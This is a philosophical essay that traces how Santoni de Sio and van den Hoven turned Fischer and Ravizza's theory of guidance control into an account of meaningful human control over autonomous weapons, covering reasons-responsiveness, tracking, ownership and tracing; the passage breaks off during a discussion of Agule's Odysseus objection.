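# From guidance control to meaningful human control: how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility

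## A car that can only turn right: guidance control and regulative control

Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over an autonomous system that keeps people responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. In 2015 the campaign group Article 36 stated the principle that people, rather than algorithms, should keep control of decisions to use lethal force and moral responsibility for them. Support was broad. Denmark wanted all use of force to stay under such control, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. But nobody had explained in any detail what this control is. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) identified this as the main problem, because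 policy-makers and engineers who accepted the principle still could not derive a law or a design requirement from it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology at Delft, took the missing account from the debate on free will. Their source was *Responsibility and Control*, a 1998 book in which the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out when a person is responsible for an action. That theory concerns individuals making their own decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to change it to apply it to drones and cars, and some of the changes are larger than they first appear.

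One worry behind the principle is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. Suppose an armed drone picks its own target and kills civilians by mistake. The programmers did not choose the target, and the commander did not foresee the error. A court could still convict someone, but criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A conviction without them would be unfair and, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, hard to get.

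Keeping a human "in the loop", so that the machine cannot fire until a person does something, is not a sufficient remedy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show this with an example from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which an operator's whole task is to push a button, by reflex, when a light goes on. She is present and helps to cause the attack, but she lacks the information and options to influence it in any way that matters. Even if she pushed the button deliberately, she might misjudge what the system can do, or be in no psychological state to respond well to what is happening. Writers disagreed about what more was needed. Some wanted a human decision shortly before each attack, while another thought proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures would be enough. Without an account of control, there was no good way to choose between these views.

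### Two cars

Fischer had worked since the early 1980s on whether someone can be responsible for an action if he could not have done anything else. He thinks this is possible, and *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) introduces the kind of control involved with two examples of a driver who wants to turn right. In the first, the car works properly. The driver signals, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner, and if he had wanted to go left, the car would have gone left. In the second, the steering has a fault he doesn't know about. It works properly when he steers right, so the car behaves exactly as the first one did, but if he had tried to turn in any other direction, it would have veered to the right in the same way.

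The driver guides both cars to the right, which Fischer calls guidance control. He also has the power to guide the working car elsewhere, which Fischer calls regulative control. He lacks that power in the broken car. Fischer says the driver controls this car but does not have control *over* it.

Guidance still requires more than causation. According to Fischer (2010) in *Precis of My Way*, a driver who sends the car to the right by sneezing or having a seizure does not guide it. The operator who pushes a button by reflex is closer to the sneezing driver than to someone steering either car.

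Fischer notes that the example also works without a mechanical fault, using a driving school's car with two sets of controls. The pupil steers right, and the instructor would have forced the car right if the pupil had shown any sign of wanting to go another way. The pupil guides the car, while the instructor can intervene but takes no part in the steering. Someone supervising a self-driving car is in roughly the same position as the instructor.

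Fischer admits a weakness in the example. The driver of the broken car could not have gone left, but he could have decided or tried to. The same holds for John Locke's much older case of a man who stays in a room for his own reasons, unaware that the door is locked. Perhaps the driver and the man are responsible because they had these remaining alternatives. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described cases meant to remove these alternatives too, by having the obstacle act on the person's mind.

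In Fischer's (2012) version, from *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, a loyal Democrat named Black has secretly placed a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Romney, the chip will make him decide to vote for Obama, and do so. Jones decides for Obama on his own, so the chip only monitors him. It seems that Jones could not have voted, or even chosen, otherwise. Yet it would be strange to deny him credit or blame for the vote because of a device that never intervened. If that is right, the principle of alternative possibilities, on which a person is responsible only if free to do otherwise, is false.

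Critics pose a dilemma about whether Jones's earlier states of mind determine his choice. If they do not, he can at least begin to choose Romney before the chip intervenes, so he has an alternative after all. If they do, anyone who calls him responsible assumes that a person can be responsible for a causally determined choice, which is the point in dispute. In reply to the first case, Fischer mainly hopes that somebody can construct an example in which only "flickers of freedom" remain, too slight to make anyone responsible.

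Fischer has an argument for the deterministic half. Suppose Black can predict Jones's choice from a reliable sign, such as which eyebrow Jones raises just before choosing. Jones could have raised the other eyebrow, but an involuntary twitch is a poor basis for responsibility. Fischer concludes only that if Jones is *not* responsible, this is not because he lacked alternatives. He argues separately about whether causal determination undermines responsibility in some other way.

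Widerker and Goetz, in *Fischer against the dilemma defence*, argue that this attempt fails too. Fischer himself calls the lesson of these cases highly controversial, and suspects that a survey might find most philosophers who think about them unconvinced. The distinction between the two kinds of control does not depend on who is right, since the car examples show that guiding an action differs from being able to do otherwise. The dispute is over whether guidance control is enough for responsibility.

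### What it takes for a mechanism to respond to reasons

An agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way an action comes about. In one of his examples, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks quickly and jumps in. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him jump in anyway. Matthew could not have done otherwise, but he acted from ordinary practical reasoning, which is a different mechanism from the overwhelming urge that would have replaced it. Fischer concedes that he has no explicit criterion for telling mechanisms apart and relies on clear cases.

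Responding to reasons has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. In an example adapted from Todd and Tognazzini's *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008), a woman buys a concert ticket for $50. The mechanism behind her decision is receptive if, deciding in the same way, she would see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. It is reactive if she would then act on that reason and not buy the ticket.

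*Strong* reasons-responsiveness: if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism operated, she would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and act accordingly. The scenario to look at is the one most like the actual situation. Suppose, then, that the $50 is the last of her rent money. If she knows perfectly well that she should pay the rent and buys the ticket anyway, she is not strongly responsive. But she is surely responsible for spending the rent. Nathan Stout, in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, makes the point with a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and steals all the same. A theory that demanded strong responsiveness would excuse everyone with a weak will. (Fischer compares this strong notion to what Robert Nozick called tracking, a word that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were to make their own.)

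*Weak* reasons-responsiveness requires only that there be at least one possible scenario, with the same mechanism and the same laws of nature, in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The woman who spends her rent money on a ticket meets this condition because she would refuse to pay $5 million for it. So does a buyer who would refuse to pay $5 million but would happily pay $6 million. That buyer does not seem to understand what a price is, and Todd and Tognazzini conclude that she is not responsible for buying the ticket unless she can make sense of this pattern.

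Fischer and Ravizza settled on *moderate* reasons-responsiveness, which requires more of an agent's receptivity than of her reactivity. Her receptivity must be regular, meaning that the reasons she would recognise, some of them moral, form a pattern that an outsider who knows her values and beliefs could understand. They imagine a third party interviewing her about actual and hypothetical cases. Her reactivity need only be weak, so a single scenario in which she acts on a sufficient reason is enough. The woman who spent her rent meets this standard, since her view of prices and obligations is sane and some price would stop her. The buyer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million fails it.

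The other scenarios test the mechanism that actually operated, so they do not bring back the alternatives that the broken car was supposed to make unnecessary. We call a glass in a padded crate fragile because it would break if someone dropped it without the padding, even if nobody can get it out of the crate. In the same way, Jones's ordinary reasoning is responsive if, left to run, it would have led him to vote differently given good reasons to do so. He cannot bring such a scenario about, since the chip would intervene first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, citing the 1998 book, also hold that the alternatives serve to establish a disposition of the actual mechanism and do not imply that the agent could realise them.

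Critics have objected most to the low bar for reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza defend it by saying that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism which can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele replied with the case of Fred, an agoraphobe who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home by their definition. They say that his fear is strong but not irresistible, unlike the case of someone whose brain another person is manipulating, and that being responsible does not by itself make him blameworthy. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe a milder case, in which a depressed friend fails to come to the airport but would have left her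 flat for a million dollars. They count her as responsible, but less so than a friend who stayed in to watch a film. They also find it plausible that even minimal reactivity should require reacting in more than one scenario.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use the example of an agoraphobe. He sees that he ought to go into the street to help someone, but finds it extremely difficult because of his phobia. They class him with people whose mechanism is not responsive enough to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza would agree if his fear were irresistible, but not if it were only very strong, like Fred's. Their 1998 theory requires only that the mechanism react to a sufficient reason in one possible world. In the 2018 version, the agent must be able to recognise strong reasons and bring himself to act on them "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". This is too strict as a reading of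 the 1998 theory, but it is probably the better standard for machines, since few people would trust a weapon that held its fire for good reason in only one imaginable case.

Todd and Tognazzini also see a problem with how the theory treats the recognition of reasons. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise yours as a reason not to slap you. The theory does not require perfect receptivity to reasons, and Tony's is regular enough for him to have guidance control. Yet blaming him seems unfair, because he could not have recognised the one reason that mattered. One repair they consider is to add a requirement that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present.

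A mechanism that responds well to reasons may not be enough for guidance control, because someone could have installed it by hypnosis or secret brain stimulation. Fischer denies that the victim's reasoning would then be her own. He and Ravizza therefore add a second condition, ownership, which requires the agent to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. This involves seeing herself as someone whose choices affect the world and to whom others may fairly react.

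### Why begin with a theory of persons

Guidance control belongs to compatibilism, the view that people can be morally responsible even if earlier events fully cause their actions. Compatibilism appeals to Fischer partly because he thinks our standing as responsible agents should not "hang on a thread", as it would if physicists could abolish it by finding that the laws of nature hold with a probability of 100 per cent and not 99. Libertarians about free will hold that responsibility requires a special power to act in ways that earlier events do not fully cause. Free-will sceptics agree that responsibility would require this power but think nobody has it, so they conclude that nobody is ever responsible.

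Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose among these positions with machines in mind. Scepticism is no use to them, since it leaves no responsibility to preserve. They suggest that if responsibility rests on a special power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine may seem to end responsibility for it. Compatibilists don't think responsibility requires such a power. The argument is a little quick, because a libertarian could say that a general who freely orders a launch is responsible for it, whatever the weapon. Still, if a person can be responsible for an action because ordinary causes connect it to their reasons, there is no obvious reason to think that responsibility must end whenever those causes include a device.

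In the older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume, an action is free if it comes from the agent's own desires and not from outside force. But a seriously disordered person may also act from his own desires, and so may an operator who pushes a button. Present-day compatibilists therefore require rational control, the capacity to govern one's actions in light of reasons. Fischer and Ravizza had worked out in detail what that capacity is.

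Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the free-will debate. They call guidance control a promising starting point "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". This neutrality is reasonable when the aim is to show that a weapon is not under meaningful human control. They present their two conditions as necessary, and a critic who thinks that responsibility also requires the freedom to do otherwise would add a condition without removing either of theirs. Coates and Swenson point out that incompatibilists can accept reasons-responsiveness as one requirement among others. A weapon that fails the two conditions would therefore also fail on a good many rival theories. But the theory's merits matter a great deal for concluding that a highly autonomous weapon *is* under meaningful human control and that its commander is responsible for what it does, because that conclusion assumes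 that guidance control is all the control responsibility requires.

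## A weapon aimed where children may be: how reasons-responsiveness became tracking

In Fischer and Ravizza's examples, the mechanism behind an action is inside one person. When Matthew sees the child and jumps, the mechanism is entirely his own thinking. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon thinks too, but the weapon's sensors and software determine much of what happens next, including who dies. Anyone who wants to apply guidance control to her has to decide where her mechanism ends.

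Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as part of the process by which a person decides. They note that Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of the workings of an individual mind or brain, and they appeal to philosophers and cognitive scientists who think that minds extend beyond the brain. The best-known statement of this view is Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 paper on the "extended mind". Its central example is a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. If tools can be part of how people decide, the conditions for guidance control can apply to a commander together with her drone.

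A notebook is a weak precedent for a drone, because its owner wrote the entries and can check any of them, whereas a commander may have little idea how the drone classifies what its cameras pick up. But the argument doesn't depend on the idea of the extended mind. In Fischer's loose sense of "mechanism", the drone is plainly part of the mechanism behind this attack, whether or not it is also part of the commander's mind.

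If the drone is part of the commander's mechanism, ice on a camera fifty kilometres away could make that mechanism less responsive to reasons even though nothing about her had changed. This odd consequence conflicts with a principle that the philosopher Yishai Cohen thinks Fischer and Ravizza should accept: whether a person's mechanism is reasons-responsive depends only on that person's intrinsic properties. Cyr and Tognazzini, who discuss the principle in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, grant that it sounds right, because a person's capacity to make decisions does not seem to depend on what is happening across town. Fischer and Ravizza never explicitly endorsed it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to reject it, because the control they describe belongs to the commander and her equipment together.

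### The place Fischer already had for a weapon

Fischer's own theory handles weapons differently. When an action has consequences beyond the agent's body, Fischer divides the events leading to them into two stages. The mechanism that produces the bodily movement must be moderately reasons-responsive, as before. The process from the movement to the outcome only has to be "sensitive to bodily movement", which means roughly that a different movement would have led to a different outcome. To test this, we keep the type of process the same and ignore any backup, such as a second drone waiting to hit the same house in case the first never took off.

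On this account the weapon belongs to the outer process, along with bullets and falling rocks, and Fischer requires very little of that process. In Horowitz and Scharre's example, an operator pushes a button when a light goes on. If her push is strictly a reflex, like a knee jerk, her mechanism does not respond to reasons and she has no guidance control. But she may only be well drilled, and would still take her hand away if smoke came out of the console or a colleague shouted that the light was faulty. If she also has a normal grasp of reasons, her mechanism is moderately responsive. The outer process meets its requirement even more easily, since no missile would have flown if she had kept her hand still. So she has guidance control of the deaths that follow, although the software chose the target and she knew nothing about it.

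Fischer would not have to blame the operator, because she may well fail the conditions of responsibility that concern what an agent knows. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer 2006) explains that his account covers the conditions that concern freedom and keeps them separate from those about knowledge. This division is sensible for a theory of persons, but people who call for meaningful human control want to say that this operator lacks *control*, and the two-stage account does not let them. They can say so if the weapon counts as part of the mechanism, because the sensors and software must then respond to reasons too, and a missile that would have hit the building whoever was inside does not respond to them.

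A more modest repair would leave the weapon in the outer process and require that process to be sensitive to reasons as well as to the operator's movements. This would demand as much of the weapon without enlarging anyone's mechanism. The choice matters mostly for ownership, because Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to take responsibility for her mechanism, but not for every process her movements start.

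### From knowledge to tracking

To explain what it means for a weapon to respond to reasons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge, which deals with cases in which someone has a true and justified belief but still does not seem to know. They update an example from Jonathan Dancy. Federer is beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final when you go to the kitchen for coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back to see Federer serving for the match, so you switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief was true and based on good evidence, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

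On Nozick's account, you know something only if your true belief tracks the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature. This means that you would not believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true. These conditionals are subjunctive. They concern what would happen in other situations, so a run of correct answers does not establish them. The 2018 version also holds fixed the method someone uses to form a belief, much as Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the mechanism, which makes the two theories fairly easy to join.

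Suppose a soldier uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks this fact if two things hold:

- If children were not present and she used the system to find out, it would not indicate that they were.
- If children were present and she used the system to find out, it would indicate that they were.

A detector that never reports children satisfies the first conditional and fails the second, while a detector that reports children everywhere does the opposite. Both faults count equally under the conditionals, but missing a child is morally much worse than a false alarm, because the child may die, whereas a false alarm means a lost military opportunity.

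Detecting the children does not protect them if the weapon still fires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require a "dual-tracking relation", in which the system also tracks the moral reasons of the relevant people and puts them into effect. In their example, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the commander could in principle regard as a legitimate target. This changes her reasons, and the system should change its behaviour accordingly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with crisis-management technology, calls the two relations *world-tracking* and *reason-tracking*. World-tracking means representing the relevant facts accurately enough for the task, and reason-tracking means responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the responsible humans.

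The tracking condition is that, to be under meaningful human control, a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that whose reasons are relevant depends on the case.

The theory of persons has no counterpart to "demonstrably and verifiably". Matthew responds to reasons whether or not anyone tests him, and the interviewer who would question him is imaginary. The larger change is in who has to recognise the reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza, the agent has to recognise them through the mechanism, and some of them must be moral. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a system to have any general capacity for moral understanding. The weapon has to detect that children are there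 and behave as people's reasons require, but people can still be the ones who judge that the presence of children counts against firing. World-tracking and reason-tracking are therefore more than new names for receptivity and reactivity. The change is reasonable, because without it no simple machine could be under meaningful human control, however reliably it did what people wanted.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts the idea more briefly, saying that the system would have behaved differently had the reason been different. This condition is too weak. A weapon that fired *only* when children were present would meet it, since it would behave differently without them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid the problem by requiring the system to respond "in the right way".

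World-tracking can also depend on the user. They imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

In February 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). In US media accounts relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026), Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Analysts had noticed in 2019 that the site's use had changed, but they recorded this in a system not linked to the main intelligence database. Some US Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag stale information. Palantir denies responsibility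 for the data or for spotting flaws in it. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and AI's part in the strike remains unresolved. If the reports are right, this would be a failure of world-tracking.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

A system can get the facts right for a while by responding to something other than those facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. They say it classified new pictures without fail and was only later found to be responding to the background. But in the original experiment, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Ribeiro and colleagues made a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 20 photographs hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs,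 the model labelled the animal a wolf if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The researchers then showed people ten of the model's predictions. Eight were correct, but the model had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked whether people trusted the model, first with the predictions alone and then with explanations of what had led to them. Trust dropped substantially once people saw the explanations, though the sample was small.

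The experiment is ten years old and used a very crude model, but it is still a clear example of what tracking excludes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a program which tracked wolves would give the right answer "in a great variety of possible worlds", with snow and with green vegetation. The variety matters because a subjunctive conditional, on the usual reading, concerns the situations most like the actual one. If all the wolves in the region live in snow, those situations contain no wolves on grass, and a snow detector does well in all of them. Testing across a wider range of situations is more important for a weapon than for a photo program, because an enemy can deliberately change the background.

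Engineers have begun to test driving software for tracking. *CARE Drive* (2026) sets out a way to check whether vision-language models, which process images and text, respond to explicit human reasons when they make driving decisions. It compares a model's inputs with its outputs and needs no access to the model's internal workings, which suits the requirement that responsiveness be verifiable. But someone has to think of including a husky in snow before such a test can expose a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow around them. Ribeiro's participants were shown such a picture, and some still trusted the model until they saw the explanations.

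### Strong, moderate or "reasonable"

Nozick applied the idea of tracking to value as well as to truth, and Fischer compares this "tracking value" to *strong* reasons-responsiveness. In "Moral Responsibility for Actions", the third chapter of their book, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that strong responsiveness is too much to require for moral responsibility. So by turning to Nozick, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to have adopted the standard that Fischer and Ravizza had rejected.

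Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven immediately soften the tracking condition. They don't want to exclude machine-learning systems just because these work with probabilities, so they require only a "reasonable threshold" of reliability, which depends on the purpose. A weapon can then fail occasionally and still count as tracking. This is weaker than strong responsiveness, but it isn't moderate responsiveness either, as an invented example shows.

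Suppose there are ten situations in which there is sufficient reason for a weapon not to fire, such as children near the target, a hospital nearby, or soldiers surrendering. In nine of them the weapon recognises the reason, but only in the sense that its software marks the situation as one in which it must not fire. In the tenth, thick smoke hides the children and the weapon fails to detect them. Of the nine situations it recognises, it holds its fire in one and fires in the other eight.

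This weapon can satisfy moderate responsiveness. It recognizes reasons in a regular pattern, and an outsider could understand why it failed in the smoke. Holding its fire for the right reason in one situation is enough for weak reactivity. Yet it fires wrongly nine times out of ten, which nobody would call a reasonable threshold.

Fischer and Ravizza defended this low bar for people by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", a single general capacity. Since Fred the agoraphobe would run from a fire, they say that his mechanism can also react to the reason he actually had for going out, his daughter's wedding. This is somewhat plausible, because when someone does for a large enough reward what she had said she couldn't do, we tend to think she could have done it all along.

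A weapon has no such general capacity to respond to reasons unless somebody builds one. One piece of code may stop it from firing at a roof with a red cross, while nothing connects its child detector to the trigger. We then can't infer from its sparing hospitals that it can hold fire when it detects children. Even if a single neural network runs the whole weapon, it may spare hospitals and still fire at children, so testers have to check how it responds to each kind of reason.

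Todd and Tognazzini say that commentators have widely criticised the claim as it applies to people, too, and name Derk Pereboom, Michael McKenna and Gary Watson. McKenna suggests making the reactivity requirement strong enough to meet such objections but still weaker than the receptivity requirement. Fischer calls the claim "not entirely uncontentious". He is open to a stricter condition with "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction in an outer sphere, such as Fred's to the fire, would not necessarily show enough responsiveness for responsibility. He thinks the main parts of his theory would survive this change, but he doesn't say where the borders between spheres lie. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's threshold is similar in spirit to this revised theory, and leaves open much the same question of where to draw the line.

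Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the tracking condition both as a requirement that designers must meet before anyone uses the weapon and as a condition for holding someone responsible afterwards. How strict the threshold should be depends on the use. A strict threshold protects the people at the target when it governs design, but when it governs responsibility it protects the commander, who can point to the failure of tracking and say that the weapon was not under her control. Fischer and Ravizza rejected strong responsiveness because it would likewise have excused the weak-willed.

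A reliability threshold also limits how often a system fails, regardless of whether the failures make sense. McKenna recalls Fischer and Ravizza's point that a pattern of responses to reasons must be understandable. Suppose Edwina would refrain from helping Edward only if he wore a Yankees hat, had just sung a Beatles song, or smelled of garlic. She responds to several reasons, but the pattern is perverse, and adding more scenarios like these would not improve it. Now suppose two weapons each detect children 95 times in 100, but one misses them in thick smoke and the other when they wear yellow. A commander can plan around smoke, but she would hardly think to ask about yellow coats. The requirement of an understandable pattern distinguishes these weapons, although their detection rates are the same. *CARE Drive* partly restores this requirement by looking for responsiveness that is "systematic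 and interpretable".

### The reason a weapon cannot recognise

It is hard to imagine a person like Tony, who can see anyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. Such a selective failure would be unremarkable in a classifier. A detector might find children in every posture except lying under a blanket and still have an excellent overall record.

Todd and Tognazzini consider a reply on Fischer and Ravizza's behalf, that Tony's pattern of recognition is too strange to be understandable, so his mechanism is not regularly receptive and he is not responsible for slapping you. They answer that he would then not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he sees that her pain is a reason not to. This result is awkward for a person but acceptable for a weapon. If a weapon has an inexplicable blind spot, an air force can ground it for all missions, including those on which it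 would have worked, without doing it an injustice.

Todd and Tognazzini also ask whether recognition might be "all of a piece", at least within one type of reason. If a friend admits that he should not have broken a promise to Jim, but claims he can't see why breaking one to Jill was wrong, you would suspect him of being obstinate. They find this idea appealing but insufficient, because Tony could recognise every other type of reason and still be entirely blind to pain as a reason. The idea fails for classifiers even within one type, since Ribeiro's model classified a wolf in snow as a wolf but a wolf without snow as a husky.

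They prefer to repair this by requiring receptivity to the actual reason. There must be some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present and the agent recognises it. This is still lax for a machine, since one imaginary scenario in perfect light would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the condition stricter by requiring responsiveness to the reasons relevant in the circumstances. A weapon that responds to hospitals and surrenders but never to children fails their condition wherever there are children, which is an improvement on the original theory. But this improvement is easily lost if the threshold is applied to all targets together. If children are present at only one target in a hundred, a weapon could fail to recognise them every time and still be right in 99% of cases, so it has to meet the threshold for children separately.

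## The drunk driver, the pilot and the commander: how ownership became tracing

A weapon may reliably detect children and hold its fire when they are present, even though nobody who built or launched it understands it well or thinks of its attacks as their own doing. Fischer and Ravizza added the ownership condition to deal with a similar problem in a single person. The mechanism behind a person's actions may respond to reasons even though a manipulator installed it. Fischer mentions *The Manchurian Candidate*, a thriller about a soldier whose captors have secretly brainwashed him.

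An agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which on Fischer and Ravizza's account has three parts:

- She sees that her choices have effects in the world.
- She accepts that others may fairly react to her, with gratitude or resentment for example, because of those effects.
- She holds both views on appropriate evidence.

The last clause matters because a manipulator who can install a mechanism could install the first two beliefs along with it. The agent takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary practical reasoning, so she doesn't have to do it again for every action. Fischer insists that she must really hold the beliefs, not just profess them. Awkwardly, someone who has never come to see herself as a fair target of blame is therefore not responsible, however well she reasons. Many philosophers have disliked this subjective element, and Fischer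 says he could give it up if necessary and keep his main claims.

### The drunk driver

Without ownership, someone who responds to reasons perfectly well can be excused, while tracing can make someone responsible who doesn't respond to them at all. Agule (2016), in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, retells Fischer and Ravizza's example of Max, who drinks until he is "almost oblivious to his surroundings", tries to drive home and kills a child at a crossing. By assumption, Max is unresponsive to reasons both when he decides to drive and when he hits the child. We still blame him because he was responsive when he was drinking.

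Fischer and Ravizza's rule concerns two times. Suppose a person acts from a responsive mechanism at T1, and we can reasonably expect her to know that this will or may lead to her acting from an unresponsive one at T2. Then she can be responsible for what she does at T2. The Supreme Court of Minnesota reasoned similarly about a hit-and-run driver who blamed his prescribed medicine. He had a defence if it had made him temporarily insane and he had neither known nor had good reason to know that it would. (Agule adds that few real drunk drivers are like Max. Drink usually impairs people's reasoning without destroying it, so most of them are partly responsible even without tracing.)

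The 1998 book treats tracing and ownership as separate ideas. Pages 49 and 50 introduce tracing as a refinement of reasons-responsiveness, and pages 207 to 239 explain ownership in terms of taking responsibility. Max's case shows the difference, because nobody manipulated him but he is not responsive to reasons while driving. Agule sets ownership aside in a footnote because it has no bearing on tracing.

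Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless write that the ownership condition "may be characterized in terms of a tracing condition". One of their illustrations of ownership shows how easily the two are confused. If you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you know that you are relying on a random device, and you have to accept that others will hold you accountable for the result. But a coin does not respond to reasons, and your responsibility for the result is traced to your earlier choice to toss it.

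Merging ownership with tracing makes more sense for machines than for people. When an autonomous weapon fires, there may be nobody acting at that moment, so anyone who takes responsibility for the attack must have done so earlier. The same inquiry into earlier events can then establish both who took responsibility and whose actions led to the attack.

### What the earlier person could foresee

Tracing requires foresight as well as control. Max is an easy case because everyone knows what alcohol does to driving. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that in many other cases where we seem to need tracing, the earlier person could not have foreseen the outcome. His main example is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off long-serving employees in a rude and insensitive way without giving it a thought. At fifteen, Jeff noticed that the boys who attracted girls were jerks, so he set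 out to become one, and before the school year was over he no longer had to pretend. Even if he now cannot help it, we still hold him responsible for how he handles the layoffs, yet no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen them. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine our view of the knowledge that responsibility requires, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

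Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, doubt that Jeff cannot help it, since we normally assume that a jerk can rise above his habits. But even if he can't, they think the objection describes the outcome too narrowly. Jeff could have foreseen that he would treat *some* people badly because he had become a jerk, and they think this is enough, even though he could not have foreseen that he would fire these people on this day in this manner, or perhaps that he would ever fire anyone. Vargas considers changing the story so that young Jeff thinks he is only becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected to treat people badly.

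Suppose a designer's target classifier learns to pick out soldiers by the colour of the ground behind them, which she didn't foresee. On Fischer and Tognazzini's view, she may still be responsible if she could have foreseen the outcome under a broader description. But a broad enough description is always available. Anyone who builds a learning system can foresee that it will sometimes make harmful mistakes, but anyone who builds an ordinary car can also foresee that it may cause harm. Fischer and Ravizza's rule, read literally, requires even less, because the person at T1 only has to be able to foresee the unresponsive mechanism, not the harm.

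The broad description works for Jeff because he chose to be rude and then was rude, so it describes what was wrong with his choice. The designer chose to make something useful, and knowing that it will err somewhere doesn't tell her what to do differently. It would be fairer to ask whether she could have foreseen the fault in enough detail to act on it. "It may rely on the background" is detailed enough, because she can test the classifier on soldiers standing on other ground. Ten years after the experiment with huskies and wolves, she has little excuse for not foreseeing this fault. If the system learns something of a kind nobody has met before, Vargas's last option seems right, and she is not responsible for that particular outcome. She may still be responsible for releasing a system whose behaviour she could not predict.

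Two of Vargas's other cases are closer to engineering. Ruben comes home from a football match after a few beers, throws his small niece into the air as he always does, and drops her. Fischer and Tognazzini say he could have foreseen that he might drop her, though not that he would. Paulina, on her first visit to Florida, freezes in fear while an alligator takes her two-year-old son. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible, but say that if she is, it is because she didn't find out about the local wildlife before she went.

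Some philosophers think we can blame the drunk driver without tracing. Matt King holds him responsible for drinking recklessly or negligently and for the foreseeable consequences. Tiffany, in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, likewise treats extreme intoxication as a matter of causing harm rather than of carrying earlier guilt forward to a later act. This approach fits weapons rather well, because a weapon has no guilt that could pass to or from anyone. A commander would be responsible for launching the weapon and for the foreseeable consequences.

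Negligence is harder to explain on either approach. In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray sets out King's argument that tracing a negligent act leads to a regress. Pete gets very drunk without thinking about the risk, and then crashes. If we trace the crash to his decision to drink, we find that he was unaware of the risk then too, so we have to look further back, and so on. Murray replies that there are at least two kinds of negligence and that one of them does require tracing. The designer who never thought about backgrounds is in Pete's position. But if she knew she had to run certain tests and skipped them, the regress stops there, even if she had no idea what the tests would have shown.

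### The pilot's check

Agule has a different objection, which bears directly on handing decisions to machines. Odysseus made himself incapable of steering so that he could sail safely past the Sirens. If this had led him to do wrong later, Agule says, he would have been unlucky but not blameworthy, whereas a theory with tracing exposes him to blame.

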